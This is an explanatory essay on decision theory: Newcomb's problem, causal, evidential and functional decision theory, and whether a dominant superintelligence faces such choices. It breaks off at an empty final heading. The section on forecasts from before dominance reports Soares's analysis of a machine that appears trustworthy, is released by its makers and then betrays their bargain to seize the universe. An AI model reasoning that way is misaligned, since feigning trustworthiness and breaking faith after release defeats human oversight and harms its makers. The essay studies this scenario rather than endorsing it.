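# Would Superintelligent Agents Face Newcomb-like Decisions? Dominant Agents, Acausal Correlation and Convergence in Decision Theory

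## What is a Newcomb-like decision, and what is a dominant agent?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the act with the highest total. Most decision theorists accept some form of this rule but disagree about which probabilities to use. The disagreement becomes apparent in Newcomb-like decisions, where the agent's choice is evidence about, or logically tied to, something it does not physically cause. For example, somebody may have predicted the choice, or somebody elsewhere may be reasoning in the same way.

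Most discussions imagine a human making the choice. A stranger case is a superintelligence, an agent far more capable than any human, that already controls nearly everything it could affect. Whether such an agent would still face Newcomb-like decisions depends on what makes a decision Newcomb-like.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original puzzle, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor with an excellent record forecasts the choice, sets the contents of box B, and leaves. It puts the million in box B if it foresees one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it foresees two-boxing.

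| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only box B. According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. A CDT agent gives some probability q to the million being in box B, and it uses the same q for both acts because nothing it does now can move the money. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so a CDT agent always takes both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents a defence of CDT that applies even when the predictor is perfect, on the grounds that an agent who one-boxes and collects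 the million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) says that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on its choosing that act. An EDT agent assigns the million a higher probability if it one-boxes, because its choice is evidence of what the predictor foresaw. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calculates that with a 95% reliable predictor, one-boxing has an expected value of 950,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of 51,000.

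The predictor can be far less accurate than that. Suppose it is right with probability p whichever way the agent chooses. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000p, and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000(1 − p) + $1,000p = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000p. An EDT agent will therefore one-box whenever p exceeds 50.05%. In general, the threshold is one half plus the small prize divided by twice the large one. If the large prize were also $1,000, even a perfect predictor would only produce a tie. Weak dependence between choice and outcome can therefore determine a decision if the prize that depends on it is much larger than the sure gain.

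Philosophers have argued about the case for more than fifty years. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that the predictor gave the one-boxers better options to begin with. Schwarz compares this to air travel, where passengers in business class are richer than passengers in economy, but nobody gets rich by buying the more expensive ticket. Two-boxers also argue that a friend who could see into box B would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw, so the agent may as well take both without hearing from her.

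Some defenders of CDT concede that an agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem would be wise to cultivate a disposition to one-box, but they still call the act itself irrational. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) find this unsatisfying, and they also reject the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality. They argue that a predictor who paid only agents that always pick the alphabetically first option would be rewarding a bad method, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their method.

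### Copies and superrationality

A Newcomb-like decision can arise without a predictor. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people must each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Yudkowsky and Soares give a version in which the players are psychological twins who know that they reason in the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

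These are the four payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the predictor's forecast. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out the parallel in 1979. A CDT agent defects because it cannot influence its twin, and each twin gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates if it is more than 50.05% confident that its twin will match its choice. With other payoffs, it needs more confidence to cooperate. In an example from Schwarz's textbook, the players each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that player goes free and the other gets eight years. When its partner is 80% likely to match its choice, an EDT agent stays silent, because it expects 2.4 years in prison if it does and 4 if it confesses. It would confess if the chance of matching were below two-thirds.

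The case for cooperating is strongest when the players are exact copies. If both are deterministic, start in the same state and receive the same inputs, one cannot cooperate while the other defects. This rules out the off-diagonal outcomes in the table, on which the argument for defection depends. A CDT agent still defects, because it evaluates its act as though the copy's choice would be the same whatever it did.

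In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter extended this thought into a wider argument, which he named superrationality. The prefix means "inclusive", as in "superorganism", and doesn't refer to exceptional intelligence. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* retells the argument with a donation game. Twenty people receive the same letter. Each can answer C, which gives every other player $2, or D, which gives the sender $5. They can't confer, each cares only about her own money, and they know from the letter that they think alike about unusual problems like this one. If everyone answers C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. If everyone answers D, each gets $5. A lone defector would get $43. D dominates because it pays a player $5 more than C whatever the others do.

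A superrational player answers C anyway, because she expects the others to reach the same conclusion she does. Hofstadter compared the players to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13. The children do not choose the answer, and all who calculate correctly get the same one. The players need not reason exactly alike. Answering C forgoes $5, so an EDT player expects to gain from it if her own C is evidence of more than 2.5 additional cooperators on average. With nineteen other players, each one's chance of cooperating would have to be about 13 percentage points higher given her C, and the necessary difference shrinks as the number of players grows.

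Dependence of this kind between the decisions of agents who cannot influence each other is called acausal correlation. Information about the other agents' choices can weaken it, as Oesterheld illustrates with a story about a postal worker. On her way to post her C, a player meets a clerk who has read the replies to such games for years and now predicts them almost flawlessly. The clerk tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her own choice is now hardly any evidence about theirs, so D looks best. But the clerk has given every other player similar news, and they have reasoned as she did. The information is useful to each player individually, but they all end up worse off because everyone received it.

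### Predictors, copies and genes

A choice can be correlated with something it does not cause because of a prediction, a shared way of reasoning, or a common cause. Theorists disagree over whether an agent should treat a correlation due to a common cause like the other two. The usual examples of a common cause are medical. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes a hypothetical study in which people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who do not. A second study finds that a gene, CGTA, makes its carriers both prone to abscesses and fond of gum, although chewing gum itself protects the throat.

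| Death rate | Chew gum | Do not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% | 99% |
| Gene absent | 8% | 11% |

Chewing gum lowers the risk for both carriers and non-carriers, but most chewers carry the gene, so deciding to chew is evidence that one is a carrier. An agent who applied EDT naively would therefore abstain and lose the gum's protection, while a CDT agent would chew.

Two-boxers have long used such cases against one-boxers. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two founders of CDT, remarked in 1978 that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as their example of a hidden common cause. On this view, giving up $1,000 for the sake of good news is as foolish as giving up gum for it. Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, had already challenged one-boxers to explain how the cases differ.

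Yudkowsky answers with a test that asks whether the agent would bind itself in advance. Before the predictor examines it, a CDT agent would bind itself to take only box B, because that resolution causes the predictor to put the million there. The same agent would see no point in resolving not to chew gum, because no resolution changes its genes. So even a CDT agent must recognise a difference between the two problems. The test does not show that an agent who failed to bind itself should take only box B once that box is already full or empty. Showing that would require an account of why the prediction should count as depending on the choice.

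Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish these cases by what the agent's choice is correlated with. A predictor models the agent's reasoning and a copy runs it, so both get their results by working through the same problem as the agent, which a gene does not do. They compare the agent and predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, because one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green model.

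Copies of an agent, like people who share a gene, have a common cause, but two calculators can match without a shared history. If explorers found calculators computing the same sum on different sides of the universe, the natural explanation would be that humans and aliens had each discovered arithmetic. Agents who have never had any contact could likewise arrive at the same method of choosing. The argument from similar reasoning therefore has no built-in limit of distance, whereas a shared gene can link only those who inherit it.

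Defenders of EDT have a different answer, the "tickle defence". The gene presumably works by producing a craving for gum. Once an agent notices the craving, chewing gives it no further evidence about the gene, so an EDT agent can chew. The defence seems sound for agents who can inspect their own inclinations, although its proponents believe the same reasoning leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Other theorists have looked for rules that recommend both one-boxing and chewing gum. Oesterheld lists several, including Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's variant of CDT.

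### What each theory holds fixed

A single formula makes the disagreement exact. Yudkowsky and Soares write the expected utility of an act a as

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the value of an outcome, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of that outcome in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does a. Everything turns on how the agent constructs the scenario.

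Under EDT the hooked arrow is ordinary conditional probability. The agent adds "I do a" to its beliefs and updates all its other beliefs except what it has already observed. Its beliefs about the contents of box B, the twin's choice and the presence of the gene may all change with the act.

When a CDT agent evaluates an act, it imagines changing only that act and its effects, and holds everything else fixed. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online reference work, describes the agent as imagining the world exactly as it is up to the moment of choice, then running it forward under physical law. If box B is empty, it is empty whether the agent takes one box or both, so one-boxing gets the agent nothing. The twin's choice and the gene also stay fixed.

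Logical decision theories (LDT) include timeless, functional and updateless decision theory. An LDT agent supposes that its decision procedure yields a certain output. It then works out how everything that depends on that output would change, wherever someone runs or predicts the procedure, and holds everything else fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence" and treat causal dependence as a special case. Under LDT, the contents of the box and the twin's choice therefore vary with the decision, as they do under EDT, while the gene stays fixed, as it does under CDT.

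A decision procedure is a mathematical function. If it outputs "one box" for a given input, then its outputting "two boxes" for that input is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling something other than 7336. An LDT agent weighing both options must therefore ask what would follow from a mathematical falsehood, and nobody has a satisfactory general theory of such questions. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of their theory relative to CDT. They regard it as a technical gap, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

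Schwarz refereed their paper, and in *On Functional Decision Theory* he explains why he found it unconvincing. He takes the gap more seriously. In ordinary mathematical reasoning, anything follows from a contradiction. If the procedure in fact yields "one box", then supposing that it yields "two boxes" implies both that box B is empty and that it holds a million. He asks why the agent should not instead suppose something possible, such as that it is the kind of agent who two-boxes. The gap does little harm when the other party is an exact copy of the agent or runs a faithful simulation of it, because it is clear what has to match. When the two reason only roughly alike, the theory as it stands gives no measure of how much of the other's behaviour an agent should treat as changing with its own.

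### Updatelessness

The players in the postal worker's story would all have been better off if each had committed beforehand to answering C, whatever the clerk told her. Some theorists conclude that an agent should act as if it had made such a commitment. Their standard example is counterfactual mugging, in which Omega, a stock character who predicts perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

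Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Once the coin has landed tails, a CDT agent refuses because paying the $100 gains it nothing; it would have collected the $10,000 only on heads. An EDT agent also refuses, because it has already conditioned on tails and paying is no longer evidence of a better outcome. An updateless agent pays, because it acts on the policy it would have chosen before receiving its present information.

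The name "updateless" is slightly misleading, because an updateless agent does respond to what it learns. In Oesterheld's example, an agent that bites into a foul apple throws it away, since it would have resolved beforehand to do so. Deciding with and without updating lead to different acts only when somebody's treatment of the agent in one situation depends on what it would do in another. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer an updateless version of their theory, in which the agent chooses among policies, each a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation.

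In a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can also see inside box B, which the predictor fills with $1 million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. When they see the million, CDT and EDT agents take both boxes. An agent following Yudkowsky and Soares's theory leaves the $1,000, and they defend this choice by pointing out that agents disposed to take the $1,000 will almost always find box B empty.

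Schwarz calls such advice "insane" and gives blackmail as an example. Suppose a person can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Functional decision theory tells her to refuse, because a blackmailer would probably have left a known refuser alone. Schwarz replies that she is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Much of the disagreement is over whether to judge single decisions after the facts are in, or how each kind of agent fares across all the situations that predictors put them in. The updateless agent wastes money by the first standard but often does better by the second, though Schwarz points out that this too depends on the surroundings, since somebody might set out to punish agents who follow the theory.

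### Light cones and dominant agents

A dominant agent controls most of its future light cone and has no rival in it. An agent's future light cone is the part of the universe that it can ever affect. Nothing travels faster than light, so the cone includes only the places and times that a signal leaving the agent now could reach. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies are receding too fast for such a signal ever to reach them.

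The established idea closest to a dominant agent is Nick Bostrom's "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can fend off any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or even a moral code, if everyone enforced the code and it were strict enough to coordinate the whole of society. Bostrom adds that a singleton may contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals. "Singleton" is the broader term because it describes how a world is organised, and the agency at the top need not be one mind, whereas a dominant agent is a single chooser with beliefs and goals.

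Under Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach. But the universe could contain many singletons, each supreme in its own light cone, if they were too far apart for any causal contact. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, though he called the question open.

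In Yudkowsky's telling of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is a superintelligence from another galaxy and the chooser is a human being. If the chooser is instead a dominant superintelligence, there seems to be nobody left who could predict it or serve as its twin. A predictor must be able to model the chooser better than chance, and everyone else in a dominant agent's region is weaker than it is. A twin must reason as the chooser does, and the agent has no peer within reach. Agents beyond its light cone may be as capable as it is, but no signal it sends will ever reach them.

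## Would a superintelligence meet Newcomb-like decisions inside the region it controls?

Nate Soares, one of the two originators of functional decision theory, argued in 2014 that Newcomb-like decisions are the norm for humans. People form an impression of a stranger almost at once, and they pick up small facial movements that hardly anyone can control. They rely on these impressions when deciding whom to hire, live with or believe. If a person's manner gives away what she is going to do, others have responded to her choice before she makes it. The signal can be faint, since Soares requires only that it would have been different if she had been going to act differently.

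He illustrates this with a job interview. The interviewer likes candidates with a confident demeanour and dislikes shy ones. During the interview, the candidate can act boldly or timidly.

| | Confident demeanour | Shy demeanour |
|---|---|---|
| Act boldly | $100,000 (gets the job) | −$10 (the interviewer laughs) |
| Act timidly | $100,000 (gets the job) | $0 |

In Soares's interview example, people who are going to act timidly look shy, and people who are going to act boldly look confident. Once the interview has begun, a CDT candidate reasons that she has already made her impression. Acting timidly costs her nothing if she looked confident and saves her $10 if she looked shy, so she acts timidly. She therefore looks shy and gets nothing. The $10 plays the same role as the guaranteed $1,000 in Newcomb's problem.

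*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) applies the point to machines. It describes an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict cooperation, the agent can expect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting. A CDT agent defects anyway. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the programmers are right more than 75% of the time.

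### Are the everyday cases real?

Many of the human cases have a plain causal explanation. Cheating people you will deal with again can damage your reputation, so behaving well is already the right choice under CDT. Soares accepts that people usually handle these cases through concern for reputation and a sense of honour and fairness, and that these habits often work even in one-off encounters. But he objects to CDT itself, because a CDT agent can bind itself before anyone reads it, yet if it misses that chance, it sees no reason to act as if it had done so.

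Critics have also applied the tickle defence to Soares's examples. Seriously considering a mean act may cause the revealing expression. Once a person knows that she is considering it, she learns nothing more about how she looked by going through with it. In the interview example, resolving beforehand to be bold causes the confident demeanour, and CDT recommends doing so. A candidate who has already walked in looking shy cannot undo that impression by speaking up.

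Voting is another supposed real-life case, which *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) traces to the political theorist Jon Elster. Alice's vote has a negligible effect on the result and voting takes time, so if she reasons like a two-boxer she stays at home. But if like-minded citizens will decide as she does, her voting is evidence that they will vote too. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez doubts that voters generally think of their own votes this way. The philosopher R. A. Briggs argues more broadly in *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* that cases where the decision theories disagree are rare, and that one can often handle them by changing another part of the problem's description, without having to settle which theory is right.

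The critics seem right about faces and interviews, where the signal is a symptom of the agent's state of mind, which the agent can usually notice for itself. Their objection is weaker against a programmer who has the agent's code and works through its whole deliberation. Even if the agent knows its own inclinations, its final choice may still be evidence about what the programmer predicted. So even if Newcomb-like decisions are uncommon among humans, they could be common among agents whose reasoning others can inspect, and a superintelligence might start out as such an agent.

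### Prediction by weaker agents

A prediction matters to an agent only if somebody has information about its choice and responds in a way that affects the agent. Others can have such information even about a dominant agent. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Soares describes a lesser predictor called Omicron, who cannot work out what picture a person would draw but can easily tell whether she would take one box. Predicting one simple decision is much easier than modelling a whole mind. Humans could likewise be unable to anticipate a superintelligence's inventions but still correctly predict that it would gather energy or defend itself.

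If Omicron knows what each decision theory recommends but cannot tell which theory the agent will follow, the agent's choice between theories has no link to the prediction, even though each theory's output is linked to it. Humans might be in Omicron's position with regard to a superintelligence that had changed how it makes decisions.

Dominance has a much larger effect on the stakes. As the large prize in Newcomb's problem shrinks towards the sure gain, the predictor must be more accurate for one-boxing to have the higher expected value. If the prize is only double the sure gain, the predictor must be right more than 75% of the time. For a dominant agent, the relevant prize is what a weaker party could give it beyond what it could make or seize for itself, which is close to nothing inside its own region. Threats also fail there, because a weaker party can do little damage. Soares and Fallenstein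 describe a researcher who extorts $100 million from a trading program by releasing a computer virus that will cost the program $150 million unless it pays. The scheme works against a CDT agent, which pays once the virus is out, but only because the researcher can do that much damage.

A dominant agent could also predict its predictors. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses "agent simulates predictor", a puzzle that the computer scientist Gary Drescher described. The agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it simulates the predictor and learns what is in box B before choosing. The contents now look fixed, so it takes both boxes. The weaker predictor cannot simulate the agent in full, but it can work out by general reasoning that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves box B empty. The extra computing power appears to have cost the agent a million.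 An agent disposed to take only box B whatever its simulation showed would do better. Being smarter than a predictor therefore does not by itself free an agent from Newcomb-like decisions, though the agent does escape them when the predictor has no reward to put in the box.

### Forecasts from before the agent was dominant

A superintelligence that now depends on nobody may once have depended on its makers. They could have refused to build it or kept it confined, and they may have based that decision partly on a forecast of how it would behave once nobody could stop it.

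This resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver who is good at reading faces will take her to town only if he believes she will pay him $1,000 on arrival, and he cannot make her pay once they are there. Suppose her life is worth $1,000,000 to her and the driver reads her correctly with probability p. A traveller disposed to pay expects $999,000p, and one disposed to refuse expects $1,000,000(1 − p). The disposition to pay is worth more whenever p exceeds about 50.03%.

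In town, however, a CDT traveller keeps her money, because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. An EDT traveller keeps hers too, because she has already seen that she is safe, so refusing is no longer evidence that the driver left her behind. A driver who reads faces well will predict these refusals and leave both travellers in the desert. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent that follows their theory does better than both, because it pays and the driver can tell that it will.

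A newly dominant superintelligence is like the traveller who has just reached town. If it follows CDT or EDT, that theory gives it no reason to reward its makers for creating it. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, argues that people misread LDT when they hope it would lead an agent with alien goals to treat humanity well out of something like gratitude. In his example, a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible keeps a bargain when doing so results in more paperclips, which requires the other party's decision to have depended on whether the machine would keep it. An LDT agent playing against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it defects, because the rock would have "cooperated" in any case.

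Soares thinks human makers would be more like the rock than the driver. Suppose they cannreally follow the machine's reasoning. They put the chance that it will hand over half of the reachable universe at 50%, and they release it because an expected quarter of the universe is better than they hope for from the next machine. They would then release every machine that looks the same to them, whether or not it intends to hand over the half. The machine loses nothing by betraying them and doubles its paperclips. This holds even if the makers are better than chance at telling honest machines from dishonest ones in general, because Soares holds the code of this one machine fixed and asks whether they would have kept it locked up if that code were going to betray them.

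Whether the machine should pay depends on s, the share of the universe that the bargain calls for, and ε, the probability that the makers' decision depended on whether the machine would pay. Assume that the machine values resources in proportion to their quantity, and that the makers release it anyway if their decision did not depend on payment. Paying leaves it with 1 − s. A policy of refusing gives it everything with probability 1 − ε and nothing otherwise. It should therefore pay only if ε is greater than s. If the bargain calls for half the universe, ε must be more than one half. If it calls for a single star system, which Soares puts at around 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable total, any ε above that fraction is enough.

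He believes the machine could rule out even that chance. It could spend a star's worth of resources studying how its makers decided, and would probably find that they had looked in the wrong place. He compares the evidence required to about 75 independent coin tosses. This is the least secure step in the argument, because the machine would need that much confidence in its own understanding of the problem as well as in the facts about its makers. One commenter on the essay accepts its case against large shares but says it does not rule out such machines spending between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on what living humans want.

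Another commenter suggests that an updateless agent might choose a policy that favoured its makers as well as itself if it reasoned from a position where it did not yet know even which agent it was. He admits that the idea could be crazy. It requires the agent to disregard much more than the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker, who has to disregard only the news that she has reached town and knows throughout that she is the traveller.

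Better forecasting could in principle let the makers predict the machine's behavior as the driver predicts the passenger's. But the machine would have an incentive to look trustworthy whether it was or not, and Soares thinks that people who could see through this could instead build a machine that helped them without any bargain. Predictions also become less reliable over time. If, on the way to town, a passenger hears a new argument for not paying, the driver's earlier reading of her face may tell him little about what she will now do. A superintelligence would have met many new arguments since its makers last understood it.

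A dominant agent could therefore still have obligations from before it became dominant, and an LDT agent would fulfil them if a past decision had actually depended on its doing so. It would take on few new ones, because nobody in its region could again withhold help it needed, as the driver can in Parfit's hitchhiker.

### Copies across a galaxy

A galaxy is too large for one mind to run from one place. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a message from one edge would take 100,000 years to reach the other. An agent that governed the whole galaxy would have to act through many local deciders, probably copies of itself, and most of their decisions could not wait for a message. They would be unable to influence each other at the moment of choosing, but their choices would be acausally correlated because they would reason alike.

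Suppose two copies, East and West, at opposite edges of the galaxy, face the prisoner's dilemma that Soares and Fallenstein use. If each wants resources for itself, a CDT copy defects. But if both want the same thing, such as the greatest total for the network, each should add up the two payoffs.

| Total for the network | West cooperates | West defects |
|---|---|---|
| East cooperates | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
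| East defects | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Cooperating now adds 1 to the total whatever the other copy does, so CDT, EDT and LDT all recommend it. Schwarz calls functional decision theory's recommendation to cooperate with a twin "insane", but his objection does not apply here because neither copy has anything to gain at the other's expense.

Copies that run identical code can still have different goals. If each copy is programmed to maximise its own resources, "its own" refers to a different machine for each copy, and the dilemma returns. An agent that wanted to stay undivided would therefore need to give its copies a goal that does not depend on which copy is pursuing it.

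Even then, the copies would have to coordinate. Suppose East and West must each start work now on one of two projects, A or B, and a project is useful only if both build it.

| Value to both copies | West builds A | West builds B |
|---|---|---|
| East builds A | 10 | 0 |
| East builds B | 0 | 6 |

A CDT copy assigns probability q to the other copy building A. Building A is then worth 10q and building B is worth 6(1 − q), so it builds A only if q is above 37.5%. Suppose that every station has built B until now, and East puts q at 20%. East values A at 2 and B at 4.8, so it builds B. West does the same calculation and also builds B. They get 6 when they could have had 10, although switching alone would have produced nothing for either of them.

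LDT copies in the same state, with the same information, must make the same choice, and they take this into account. They compare only the 10 from both building A with the 6 from both building B, so they build A. An EDT copy that treats its own choice as evidence of the other's will do the same. CDT copies will also both build A if each expects the other to. A clever CDT agent might well expect this, since A is plainly the better project for both, but it has to get that expectation from something other than CDT.

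The advantage of LDT shrinks as the copies become less alike. After tens of thousands of years of separate experience, East might assign probability m to West still reasoning exactly as it does, and expect West otherwise to follow the old habit and build B. Building A is worth 10m to East. Building B is worth 6 in either case, because a West that reasons like East will match it and a West that follows habit will build B anyway. East should therefore build A only if m exceeds 60%. LDT has no general account of how to set m for minds that are similar but not identical.

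Some tasks require the copies to do different things, such as exploring two different sites. Suppose the network gains 10 if the two probes split up and nothing if they do not. Exact copies that use no distinguishing information will go to the same site. If each tosses a coin, they split up half the time, for an expected gain of 5. If both follow a rule such as "the copy nearer the galactic centre takes the first site", they gain the full 10. Here too the best choice depends on what the other copy will do, but the copies can solve this problem in an ordinary way, by agreeing on the rule before they set out.

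Advance planning narrows the difference between the theories in all these cases. Before it spreads out, the agent is a single chooser whose instructions will cause what its copies later do, so CDT and LDT can recommend the same instructions. They diverge again when the instructions don't cover a situation and there is no time to send a message. CDT also does not specify whether to treat the network as one agent or several. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT needs a causal model in which the agent's action is a single item, and that such a model becomes hard to draw when an agent spreads itself over several machines. The choice of model matters because East and West have a coordination problem only if each station is treated as a separate agent.

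Successors are easier to manage than distant copies because an earlier version of an agent can affect a later one by leaving it supplies, records and orders. The later version cannot causally affect the earlier one, but the earlier one may have acted on a prediction of it, as the driver acted on a prediction of the hitchhiker. Suppose an early version saves fuel because it expects its successor to spend the fuel on a project they both value. The successor has no motive to use the fuel for anything else, since it wants the project for its own sake. Only if its goals had changed would it be tempted to do so, as the hitchhiker is tempted not to pay. An agent that could foresee such a change would have good reason to prevent it.

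### Predictors that the agent builds

A dominant agent might also fill its region with machines that predict it. A supply depot 50,000 light years from the centre would have to stock up before orders arrived. The depot's forecast and the eventual order could both come from the same model of the agent's reasoning, and the agent's choice of what to order would then be evidence of what the depot already held. If the centre can pursue project A or project B, and either fails without the right supplies, this is the same game that East and West play, with the depot in place of West. The centre does well to order what it would have expected itself to order.

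Newcomb's original problem is harder to recreate inside the region. In that problem, the predictor withholds a million dollars from anyone it predicts will not give up a thousand. If the agent built the predictor and supplied the money, it already had the million and could have kept it. It would have no reason to set this up except as an experiment, or perhaps to control a disobedient copy of itself.

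An agent's ability to forecast itself also has a limit that more power would not remove. Suppose the agent asks its machine what the agent is about to do, and is disposed to do the opposite of whatever it hears. No forecast the machine announces can then be correct, even if physical law fixes everything that happens and the machine knows all of it. To be reliable, the machine must withhold its forecast until the agent has acted, or find a forecast that the agent would fulfil after hearing it. If the machine made its forecast by running an exact copy of the agent, there would be a further question of whether the agent was itself the copy.

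Of these ways in which Newcomb-like decisions could arise, only prediction by weaker agents depends on rivals, or on people who once had power over the agent. They must have had something the agent could not simply take, so total control rules out such cases, except for obligations left over from before. Copies of the agent and predictors it builds itself can create Newcomb-like decisions without rivals, and a larger domain would contain more of them. As long as they share the agent's goals, they create coordination problems rather than conflicts. If their goals diverge, the copies become rivals and face the prisoner's dilemma again, but by then no single agent controls the region.

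## Would an agent that controls its light cone still be correlated with agents outside it?

A dominant agent cannot bargain with or threaten any equals outside its light cone. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that it should cooperate with them anyway, since its own choice is evidence of what they choose. Oesterheld worked out the idea in 2017 and called it multiverse-wide superrationality, where "multiverse" means any universe big enough to hold many civilisations that can never interact.

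According to the argument for correlation, the universe is so large that it contains many agents the dominant agent can never affect, and some of them reason as it does. Its choice would therefore be evidence about theirs. Decision theories differ on whether it should act on that evidence.

### Are there other agents to be correlated with?

Astronomers have found no extraterrestrial life in the part of the universe they can observe, so the first step depends on there being much more beyond it. Several physical theories imply this. The least exotic is that space is infinite, which the physicist Max Tegmark described in 2003 as the simplest and most popular cosmological model. Time might also be infinite, even if space is finite. In a cyclic model, the universe expands and collapses repeatedly, and each cycle could produce its own civilisations. The theory of eternal inflation implies many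 universes with different particles and physical constants. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, agents also exist in other branches of reality. Oesterheld cites tentative polls in which 10% to 50% of physicists accepted that interpretation.

A large universe could still be nearly empty. If intelligent life arises in only one region out of 10⁴⁰, a universe of 10³⁰ regions probably contains nobody but us. Infinite space avoids this problem if conditions vary at random from region to region, because any chance above zero then produces infinitely many civilisations. But if the total amount of good is already infinite, it is hard to say how much an act adds. On the most extreme view, every possible world is real, so everything that can happen would happen somewhere whatever the agent did, and no act would seem better than another.

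Oesterheld also gives a practical reason to act as though the universe were large. If an agent thinks a large and a small universe are equally likely, it should plan mainly for the large one, because it would have far more correlated counterparts there and its choice would matter more. This does not hold for every goal. For example, an agent that cares about average welfare should plan for a small universe, where it can change the average more.

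The second step is easier to accept if there are enough civilisations. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, infers that there are so many that some probably contain agents very similar to humans. Some might also build superintelligences that dominate their own regions, and these would face the same question about agents beyond their reach.

Natural selection could favour superrational agents too. Oesterheld imagines a planet where near-copies regularly play donation games with each other, and those who earn more leave more copies. Agents that cooperate with their near-copies and defect against everyone else would multiply faster than agents that always defect. But he doubts that this kind of selection was strong on Earth, since most people do not seem to reason superrationally.

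### Which decision theories act on the evidence?

A CDT agent can accept all three steps. If asked to bet, it would bet that an exact copy of itself will choose whatever it chose. But as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, this evidence doesn't change how it acts.

Committing in advance to cooperate would not help a CDT agent either. Oesterheld points out that such a commitment affects only agents copied from later versions of the agent. Distant civilisations have a separate origin, so nothing the agent commits to now can cause them to cooperate. Its own future branches would be an exception if the many-worlds interpretation is true.

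EDT and LDT agents do act on the evidence, though they could disagree about some distant agents. For example, a generous act by the dominant agent might be evidence that evolution tends to produce generous minds. That tendency would be a common cause, like the gene in the chewing-gum problem. An LDT agent would ignore this evidence, while an EDT agent would count it unless the agent already knew how generous it was. Oesterheld's argument relies instead on correlations that come from similar ways of deciding, which both EDT and LDT take into account. Treutlein notes that some variants of CDT, including Spohn's, do so as well.

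### Cooperation between agents with different goals

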